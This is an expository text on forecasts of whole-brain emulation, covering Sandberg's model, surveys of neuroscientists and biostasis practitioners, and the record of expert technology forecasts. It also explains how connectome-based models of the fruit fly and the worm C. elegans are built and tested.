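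Hanson accepted that physics limits what components can do, and that prices may fall more slowly in future. He found it much harder to believe that prices would ever stop falling for good, particularly at a level high enough to rule out emulation. Growing a brain in a womb would then remain, for ages to come, a cheaper way to compute a mind than building a machine, although brains seem far from optimal as computers. He also noted that the budget range never rises, which suggests that economic growth stops too.

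The objection is persuasive against the draws that never succeed. Sandberg says that the 20% is not a serious bound on the probability of emulation, and he concedes in his appendix that a rich enough civilisation might pay for vast amounts of computing regardless of physical limits. But removing the floor does not necessarily bring the date forward. The exponential curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the acceleration after 2000, so it delays the hardware by decades even though it eventually meets any requirement. A steeper exponential would bring the hardware date forward, and scanning and neuroscience would then determine the arrival date in more of the draws.

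The assumption of a fixed budget matters less. A budget that grew 3% a year would be 4.4 times larger after 50 years. If computing power per dollar tripled every two years, the larger budget would bring the hardware date forward by less than three years. Budget growth would make a real difference only after computing prices had stopped falling.

### Guesses in, guesses out

Sandberg advises readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines probability distributions that are "the author's own guesses". Running the model 100,000 times shows precisely what those guesses imply but adds no evidence that they are right.

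The least certain guess is how long neuroscience will take. Sandberg could compare scanning, an engineering project, with the Human Genome Project, but he had nothing comparable for interpreting the scans. He argues that forecasters could choose a suitable comparison only after learning what kind of problem interpretation is, which would be too late to help. Yet the time neuroscience takes determines the outcome in 35% of the scenarios with the newer data and 51% with the older.

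Some of the other inputs are out of date. About 40% of the start dates Sandberg allowed for the industrial phase of research have already passed. If that phase has not begun, as the small pilot projects of BRAIN CONNECTS suggest, dropping those dates moves the average start from 2029 to about 2035. The model includes only processing power, on the assumption that storage would be ready many years earlier, but Zanichelli and colleagues now find that memory and the links between chips are the tighter limits. It also leaves out the price of energy, although most of its scenarios use far more power than a biological brain and some use more than the world's electricity production.

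The model is still useful because anyone can change an input and see how the result changes. It also distinguishes between two scenarios. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers will emulate small animals years before they have the computing power to emulate a human, so there will be plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come after decades of little apparent progress, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies of an emulation.

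In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) built four scenarios for 2063 from the two factors they considered most uncertain: whether engineers can build tiny probes that record from inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation exists and people use it fairly cooperatively. But the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well under 50%, as it would if the four had chances of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%.

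### How "if it ever arrives" disappeared

Sandberg himself gives a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation (WBE) before 2064 "if it ever arrives". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in a review published by the research organisation RAND, examine forecasts for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. An appendix to the review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, states that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimates "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064".

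The review by Sarma and colleagues makes two mistakes about the 2064 figure. First, it attributes the figure to the roadmap, where Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when computers would be powerful enough for each level of detail, with dates such as 2019 for networks of spiking point neurons and 2033 for level 5. The 2064 figure first appeared in version 1.2 of Sandberg's 2014 paper, when he switched to the newer computing data. Second, the review omits the condition on the estimate. It does add that the date depends on which features of neurons matter, but a reader would still take 50% as the overall chance, when the model's figure is 40% before any allowance for other obstacles.

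RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting and researchers checked the facts. Whatever caused the error, it makes the forecast look stronger than it is. RAND presents one author's guesses from a working paper as the finding of an expert roadmap, and leaves out the chance that emulation never happens.

### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

The largest survey to ask neuroscientists for emulation dates was mainly about memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) conducted it between August and October 2024 and reported it in *What are memories made of?* (*PLOS ONE*). They questioned one group of people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and another of people listed in the 2022 to 2024 abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

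| | Engram experts | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Replies | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Payment | $75 | $20 |

COSYNE neuroscientists therefore made up 89% of the sample. More than nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply, and nobody knows whether their views differ from those of the respondents. The risk of bias is smaller because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which gave enthusiasts for emulation no special reason to respond, and because about three quarters of those who started the survey finished it.

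The survey defined a whole-brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its responses are "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". This is close to the roadmap's individual emulation and much more demanding than Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal emulation. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species.

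| Median answer | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These numbers are imprecise because participants had to round their answers to one of eleven years or choose "Never". The years were every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150 and 2200. An answer of 2125 could therefore mean any year from about 2110 to 2137, and someone who expected a human emulation in 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never".

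*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey of AI researchers, instead let people choose any single year from 2012 to 5000. Their median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few very late answers raise a mean without moving a median. The neuroscientists' medians would probably change little with a finer list. Their "2125" is best read as the first half of the 22nd century.

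Neuroscientists appear to expect human emulation much later than Sandberg's model predicts. With failed draws counted, the model gives it a little over a 50% chance by 2075, while the median neuroscientist gave it 10% by that year. Part of the gap comes from the obstacles that Sandberg excluded. The survey's 10% date for humans is also decades later than Schons's target of the late 2040s, though that target is for a generic model that need not match any individual.

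### What the 40% and 62% measured

The 40% estimate from Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey of neuroscientists applies to a narrow question, though news reports could easily present it as the chance of brain emulation in general. The researchers asked participants to imagine a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, such as one made after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. In this procedure, technicians fix the brain with chemicals that lock its molecules in place and then store it at a very low temperature. All activity stops and the electrical and chemical gradients disappear, but the structure remains.

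Participants then estimated the probability that somebody could *in theory* use the map to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings of the same animal's brain cells.

Both numbers are estimates of how much a brain's structure reveals about its function, not of whether anyone will build such an emulation, when, or at what cost. The 22-point gap between them suggests how much participants thought recordings of the individual would add. The lower figure is more relevant for mammals, because no known instrument could record every cell in a living mouse or human brain.

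Participants were also split on whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Their median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and few were near the median. A statistical test supported two separate peaks. Participants seemed unaware of the split, since their guesses about other neuroscientists' answers closely followed their own.

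The dates and the feasibility estimates seem inconsistent. The median year by which participants were 90% confident of a human emulation was 2200, but their median probability that an animal could be emulated, even with ideal data, was only 62%. These answers can be reconciled, because the two medians may reflect different people and some participants may have had another route to emulation in mind. The format may also have encouraged optimism. A participant who thought emulation had a 62% chance of ever happening should have answered "Never" when asked for the 90% year, but it is tempting to pick a late year instead.

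Experts on memory could not narrow down the required level of detail much either. About 70% of participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. But a majority considered only features at the atomic scale or below unnecessary, so most of the range from which Sandberg drew his computing requirements remains possible.

### Two surveys that did not ask for an emulation date

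Two other surveys are easy to mistake for evidence about emulation dates. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed specialists in computer systems capable of subjective experience.

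| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists | Year with a 50% chance of a human emulation | 2125 (median) |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 22 biostasis practitioners | Chance that emulation can ever revive anyone preserved by 2025 | 62% (mean) |
| Caviola and Saad | 67 researchers and forecasters | Chance of any digital mind by 2050 | 50% (median) |

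McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people to take a survey, and 22 replied. Of three possible ways to revive preserved people, the practitioners considered emulation the most likely ever to work. On average, they gave a 53% chance to molecular nanotechnology, which would repair tissue with atomically precise machines, and 23% to a less precise form of cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be the first method available. The respondents also estimated dates for several advances in preservation, but McKenzie and colleagues did not ask them when emulation would be achieved.

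The practitioners' 62% happens to match the neuroscientists' higher estimate, but it is an average rather than a median and concerns people preserved with the methods of 2025 and earlier, often under poor conditions. The neuroscientists' 40%, for an ideally preserved brain without recordings of the individual, is the closer comparison. The practitioners were therefore more optimistic about brains in worse condition, although their question was easier in one respect, because reviving a single person would be enough.

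McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic, because they chose this field and some depend on it financially. Two of the three people who ran the neuroscientists' survey also have ties to the field. Kendziorra is at the European Biostasis Foundation, and McKenzie led the practitioners' survey. The third, Zeleznikow-Johnston, has written a book arguing that society should abolish death. These interests cannot have changed what neuroscientists answered, but they may explain why a survey about memory asked about preserved brains, and they could have influenced the wording. Participants read a page of background before each main section, and some commented that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear.

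Caviola and Saad's participants gave a digital mind a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. Most of them were thinking of AI. They rated brain simulations most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88% against 70% for machine-learning systems. But they gave brain simulations a median 15% chance of being the *first* digital mind, against 50% for machine learning. Their reasons included the disappointing record of projects such as the Human Brain Project, the difficulty of scanning brains, and the far greater investment in AI.

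The 50% chance by 2050 is therefore not a forecast of emulation. The 15% is not one either, because a brain simulation could arrive second or third. Caviola and Saad recruited participants through networks of people already interested in digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents those who consider the subject plausible or important.

### The record of expert technology dates

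Nobody can yet check emulation surveys for accuracy, so the nearest evidence comes from predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed 95 timeline predictions made since 1950. The predictions often differed by 50 years. About a third of those classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date in that range makes a researcher's work seem relevant and is unlikely to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death.

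Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

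When Armstrong sorted the corrected predictions again, 54% of those from general AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. Predicted dates therefore do differ with expertise, though experts' dates are not necessarily more accurate, and the people closest to the goal were the most optimistic. The tendency to predict success in about two decades also remains, but is weaker.

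The neuroscientists' date for the worm, 21 years after the survey, falls within this range. Their dates for the mouse and the human, 41 and 101 years away, are too distant to be explained by a habit of predicting that things will happen in about two decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also drew on research into when expert judgement works. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique events without feedback, such as the first human emulation. Breaking the problem into parts and building an explicit model both help. Armstrong's summary of a 2014 follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also lists the superiority of models over expert judgement as a lesson. These findings support Sandberg's approach only to a degree, because no one has been able to calibrate his model against any outcome.

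Armstrong and Sotala also drew a distinction that applies directly to emulation, between goals that require "grind", a large amount of work of a known kind, and goals that require insight. People can estimate grind fairly well, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP as examples of problems that require insight, and observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such problems.

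In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala considered emulation one of the few routes to human-level AI that its proponents had convincingly presented as grind, meaning work that needs sustained effort rather than new insight. That description suits scanning and tracing, but it suits the mapping from structure to function much less well, because nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. Sandberg in effect admits that this step may need insight by giving neuroscience a very wide probability distribution.

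Experts can also be too pessimistic. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records both underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks such as competition mathematics problems. The neuroscientists answered in late 2024, so their dates do not reflect later AI progress. The poor record of experts is therefore a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, not simply to move every date later.

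The wording of a question also affects experts' forecasts. In a large 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between events that sound nearly the same. A year earlier, the corresponding medians were 2060 and 2164. If the definition of an emulation has a comparable effect, asking about a generic brain instead of an indistinguishable copy could shift the forecast date for human emulation by decades.

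### What a median of guesses can add

Combining many answers removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part of typical size $s$ and an individual part of typical size $d$. The typical error of the average of $n$ forecasts is then

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{d^2}{n}}$$

If $s$ is 30 years and $d$ is 40, one forecaster is typically wrong by 50 years, and the average of 230 forecasters by about 30. Asking 23,000 people would hardly improve on that. Neuroscientists read the same papers and lack the same knowledge about how structure determines function, so their shared error is probably large. Sandberg's model is not a fully independent check either, because he took its level of detail from a workshop's consensus.

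A median measures opinion, so it is useful for checking claims about what the field believes. A company that promises a human emulation by 2040 cannot say that neuroscientists expect one, since the median respondent gave only a 10% chance by 2075. The responses also don't support calling emulation impossible, because only about 10% of respondents gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved.

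The first evidence on the accuracy of these forecasts will come from the worm *C. elegans*. The median neuroscientist gave a 10% chance of an emulated *C. elegans* by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2055. Success before 2035 would suggest that the field's expectations are too late, and failure by 2055 would suggest that they are too early. Either conclusion would require agreement on whether the emulated worm's behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's.

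## How a wiring diagram is turned into a working model of the fruit fly

The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median 40% chance that somebody could in theory emulate an animal's memory from a structural map of its brain. The best evidence that anatomy can reveal function comes from the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. In the autumn of 2024, two teams published models of the fly's brain. Both started from a wiring diagram and had to supply the properties of neurons and synapses that the diagram lacked. One team gave every neuron the same standard properties, while the other found the values by training its model to detect motion.

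### What the fly connectomes contain

FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories and citizen scientists, completed the first connectome of an adult fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes 139,255 neurons from one female and the 54.5 million synapses between them. The dataset includes each neuron's shape, the neurons it connects to and the position of every synapse, and it sorts the neurons into more than 8,400 types. Software predicts from microscope images which of six neurotransmitters each neuron releases.

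The map of the synapses is less complete than the map of the neurons. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but more than half of the receiving sites lie on fragments, mostly thin twigs, that nobody has attached to a neuron. As a result, only about 42% of the synapses link two identified cells. Strong connections still appear in the map, since two neurons with 30 synapses between them would keep about a dozen. Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if it has at least five synapses, which removes many false detections.

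The images don't capture most of the brain's chemistry, and they are too coarse to identify gap junctions, the electrical synapses through which current flows directly from one cell to another.

FlyWire's map stops at the neck. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, September 2026) maps a male's brain and nerve cord. It followed a 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 person-years of work, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Because the neck is intact, researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the legs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (*Nature*, 2026) provides a similar map of a female.

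Berg and colleagues found that 94% of cell types had the same form in the male and female brains they compared. This similarity matters because researchers build a model from one dead fly and test it against living ones. The mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, varies more between individuals.

### From synapse counts to spikes

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier release of the FlyWire map into a running model in five steps.

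1. They took all 127,400 neurons that people had proofread by then.
2. For each pair of neurons, they counted the synapses from one to the other.
3. They gave each neuron a sign. If software assigned GABA or glutamate to more than half of a neuron's output sites, all its connections became inhibitory. Otherwise they became excitatory.
4. They multiplied every signed count by 0.275 mV to get the strength of the connection.
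5. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

In the equations, $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ and $g_i$ is the input it is currently receiving:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $w_{ji} = 0.275 \times s_j \times n_{ji}$ millivolts after a short delay, then fades. Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

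| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Threshold for a spike | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant $T$ | 20 ms |
| Fading time of the input $\tau$ | 5 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Strength per synapse | 0.275 mV |

All but the last value came from earlier recordings and models of flies. The team fitted only the last, 0.275 mV, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

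Suppose neuron A excites neuron C through 100 synapses, and neuron B inhibits C through 40. One spike from A adds 27.5 mV to C's input. Because the input fades while C's voltage is still rising, the voltage climbs by only 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV C needs to fire.

| Spikes arriving at C | Effect on C's voltage | Does C fire? |
|---|---|---|
| One from A | Rises to −47.7 mV | No |
| Two from A, 5 ms apart | Reaches −45 mV | Yes |
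| Two from A, with one from B alongside the second | Rises to −45.3 mV | No |
| One from B alone | Falls to −53.7 mV | No |

In the last case, B has no visible effect because C was already silent. In the model, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses, and a typical connection in the fly has fewer than 10. Most neurons therefore fire only when many others excite them at once.

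To run an experiment, the team makes chosen sensory neurons fire at random times at a set average rate and records which other neurons respond. Simulating one second of brain activity takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### Predicting when a fly will eat or groom

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so Shiu and colleagues used MN9's firing to predict feeding. MN9 fired in every run when they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

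They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate or silence chosen types of neuron.

| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to take part in feeding respond to sugar? | 10 of 10 |
| Does activating each of those ten extend the proboscis? | 8 of 10 |
| Does activating each of 106 cell types extend the proboscis? | 101 of 106 |
| Does silencing each of 11 cell types make flies respond less to water? | 9 of 11 |

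Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons carrying the receptor Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would suppress feeding, but would not fully block the response to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The team also tested the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. This was a more independent test, because the 0.275 mV setting came from the feeding circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to a grooming neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the counts alone, both should excite it. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, because inhibitory neurons cancel the effect of the second. Recordings from aBN1 showed the predicted difference, although nobody had yet tested whether inhibition was the cause. Zanichelli and colleagues also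 cite a companion study that used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. Almost two thirds of these predictions came from a test of whether activating each of 106 cell types would make the fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 did, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, compared with the model's 95%. On the remaining 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%, or about 49 correct.

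The model's positive predictions in the same test are better evidence. It predicted that 11 cell types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Eleven types chosen at random would have included one or two that did. But the model missed four of the 14 types that extend the proboscis. Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, credits the model with "95% accuracy", as quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. That figure matches the model's score on this one test.

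The predictions mostly concern whether a neuron responds or a fly reacts, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The tests also involve a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, or less than 0.4%. The 91% therefore measures how well the model traces a few short pathways from the senses to the muscles, and is weak evidence of how closely the whole model resembles a fly's brain.

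Shiu and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Its neurons have no shape and do not fire until stimulated. The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides or internal states such as hunger, and its connections never change, so it cannot learn.

### Training the model on a task

Neurons differ in how they respond, and Shiu's method ignores those differences. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to recover them for the circuits that detect motion. They combined earlier partial maps into a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns that match the facets of the eye. Many of these neurons don't spike, so the model tracks their voltages instead. The strength of each connection is

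$$w_{ij} = \alpha\,\sigma\,N_{ij}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the synapse count, $\sigma$ is the sign and $\alpha$ is an unknown strength per synapse. In Shiu's model, that strength is 0.275 mV everywhere. In this model, each connection between two cell types has its own $\alpha$, which makes 604 unknowns. Every type also has its own resting voltage and response time, which brings the total to 734. The team estimated all of them by training:

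1. They showed the model clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion at every point in the picture is known.
2. A small decoder network used the neurons' activity at each instant to estimate the motion. The decoder had no memory, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.
3. A standard deep-learning method adjusted the 734 unknowns and the decoder to reduce the error.
4. The team trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 published studies, which they had not used for training.

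Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and predicted that their input neurons would not be tuned to motion.

Training a model on a task can make up for missing measurements because most combinations of the unknowns would leave the fly unable to see motion. To detect motion, a circuit has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, so some signals must arrive later than others. The known wiring limits where those delays can be. Without the wiring data, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion unknowns instead of 734, and training could find many solutions unlike the fly's.

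Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributed to the model's predictions. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still predicted responses to brightness well, but it predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Training with only the connections between cell types, instead of between individual cells, also gave poor predictions. In a separate test on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, the team used the wiring and the task to reconstruct each network's activity. The method worked better when connections were sparse, as they are in brains. The correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when neurons had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%.

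Training on the task did not always reproduce how real cells respond. In a living fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion. The 50 trained models split into three groups, in which these cells preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error, but it was less than 0.4% below the downward group's. Recording from one T4c cell would show which group is correct, and would also determine how two of the cell types that feed into it respond to light.

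The method also requires knowing what a circuit is for. Motion vision is unusually well understood, whereas many brain regions do several things at once or have no agreed function. As with Spaun, a model's success at a task doesn't show that it works the way a brain does. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gave each connection in the fly's wiring one trainable number and trained the network to do sums such as 38 + 45. Flies don't need to add two-digit numbers, so the trained values are very unlikely to be the ones in a fly's brain.

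Training can also find solutions that would be useless to an animal. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Most of the models learned to hold a direction to within about 1.6 degrees, but changing the strength of all the connections by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. A living brain presumably has to cope with larger changes.

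### How the assumptions hold up in the fly

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied Shiu's parameters unchanged to the new female map of the brain and nerve cord (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). They tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known. Seven worked as expected, four failed and four gave partial or conditional results. The score is much lower than 91%, but the test was also stricter, because a pathway had to work with the real wiring and stop working when the team gave each neuron different partners. The failures help to show which assumptions are weak.

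A model built from a wiring diagram depends on the map being accurate enough. Yad and Nabila compared the compass circuit across four flies and across different reconstructions of the same fly. Using a different program to detect synapses in one fly changed the wiring about 80% as much as switching between the two most similar flies. A trained model moved to another fly's wiring usually did little better than chance. A model moved to the other program's version of the same fly did about as badly, even after some retuning. The exact wiring does matter, though. Minnick and colleagues put their model in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of odour sources, compared with 18% after rewiring. However, they wrote the steering rule themselves, and the wiring determined only how attractive an odour was.

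*The number of synapses gives the strength of a connection.* When Shiu's team raised or lowered the strength per synapse by 30% and adjusted the stimulus to compensate, accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%. But the fitted value of 0.275 mV per synapse does not carry over reliably to another map. On the female brain-and-cord map, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second didn't activate MN9. That map records only about a fifth as many output synapses for some neurons as an earlier one did, so the fitted value may be too weak for it.

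Connection strength also cannot keep growing with synapse count indefinitely. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which runs Shiu's network on a brain-inspired chip, reports one inhibitory connection with 2,405 synapses. A single spike through it would push a resting model neuron to about −156 mV, far below a real neuron's normal range.

Modelers use a neuron's transmitter to infer whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. This works for most neurons, but mistakes can have large effects. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in their model. The software that predicts transmitters assigned the wrong one to APL, a large neuron that inhibits the mushroom body in living flies, so APL excites the mushroom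 body in Minnick's model.

One assumption is that all neurons have the same properties and their shape doesn't matter. The feeding and grooming results suggest that this is good enough for some short pathways, but it fails for motion vision. When Lappalainen and colleagues made all excitatory neuron types share one set of values and all inhibitory types another, the predictions were no better than with random values. Shape also matters for CT1, a huge neuron that spans the visual system. Its parts act almost independently, so the team had to model it as many separate units.

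Minnick's model assumes that chemical synapses carry the signals between neurons. In the fly, gap junctions also link the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump, to its motor neuron. The giant fibre could not activate that motor neuron in the model until the team added a connection by hand, equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

The lack of gap junctions also helps explain why the model handles smells badly. In living flies, 5–10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour, but in Minnick's model 68% did, whichever odour the team used. Some neurons that excite their neighbours mainly through gap junctions also have chemical synapses, which were strongly excitatory in the model. The team had to reduce the strength of these synapses to 15% of the original.

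In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) found the same problem with FlyWire's map but corrected it differently. He made 44 of these neurons inhibitory and a later connection eight times stronger. He based both corrections on earlier recordings from living flies.

*The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them.* Inhibition has no effect on a silent cell, so the model can't reproduce circuits that work by reducing activity. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model wrongly predicted the effect of Phantom, an inhibitory neuron that triggers feeding, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Steering neurons have a similar problem. In a walking fly, DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, which turns the fly toward that side. In the silent model, it drives those legs harder, which turns the simulated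 body the other way. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a little random input, DNa02 reduced activity on its own side, though the effect fell just short of their threshold.

The model leaves out neuromodulation, including the effects of neuropeptides, which may be why it failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea is essential for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, so they disabled a gene that the cell needs to make them. The flies' feeding suffered, just as it did when they silenced the whole neuron.

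The model keeps its connections fixed, which is reasonable for a one-second taste test, but a real fly's connections change as it learns. Asis added a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when an odour coincides with punishment. After 30 training trials, the response of approach-promoting neurons to the punished odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while their response to another odour changed little. Asis had to supply the learning rule and the punishment signal, because the connectome contains neither. His version of the model also fully reproduced only 8 of 13 original results from Shiu.

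### What would change in a mammal

Most of these assumptions are likely to weaken in mammals, but the rule for signs may become more reliable.

| Assumption | In mammals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A map of one animal describes others | Weaker | Most neurons have no exact counterpart in another individual |
| Synapse count gives strength | Weaker | Blue Brain's 2015 rat model averages fewer than five synapses per connection, so the strength of each one matters more |
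| Transmitter gives the sign | Stronger | Glutamate almost always excites cells in the cortex |
| All neurons have the same properties | Weaker | The same rat model needed 207 kinds of neuron for a tiny block of cortex |
| Shape doesn't matter | Weaker | Signals can interact on long dendrites before reaching the cell body |
| Chemical synapses carry the signals | Uncertain | Gap junctions are common among some inhibitory cells |
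| Neurons start out silent | Weaker | The cortex is active even at rest |
| Neuromodulation can be left out | Weaker | Sleep, attention and mood all depend on it |
| Connections stay the same | Weaker | Mammals learn more of their behaviour |

Training on a task could supply some of the missing values, but anatomy would constrain them less than in the fly. Lappalainen and colleagues could reduce the unknowns in their model to 734 because the fly's visual system repeats the same circuit hundreds of times. The mammalian cortex is much less regular, so modellers would have to estimate more values or accept cruder averages.

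Errors would also be harder to notice in a mouse. Minnick and Asis could correct the smell circuits because decades of recordings had shown how many cells should respond to an odour. Most of the mouse brain is out of reach of single-cell imaging, so modellers would often have no such recordings to check a circuit against.

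## Experiments on whether wiring determines function

The fly models reproduce some behaviour from wiring and a few assumptions. Sceptics usually point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a validated emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who hopes to build a digital brain from small-animal data, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain".

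The worm's record could mean either that anatomy does not determine function or that researchers never had the measurements needed to learn how the two are related. Experiments since 2023 have begun to distinguish between these explanations.

### Worm models since 1986

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 map combined sections from five animals, including a larva and a male, and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. It did not give the neurons' properties. A 2005 simulation of the worm's motor control had to use machine learning to fill in values that nobody had measured.

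OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011 to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to movement, ran into the same gap. Collins explains in *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation* that electrical recordings did not exist for most of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from related channels in other species and adjusted them with search algorithms. The simulated worm can crawl, but its body sends no sensory signals back to its neurons, and it cannot yet follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

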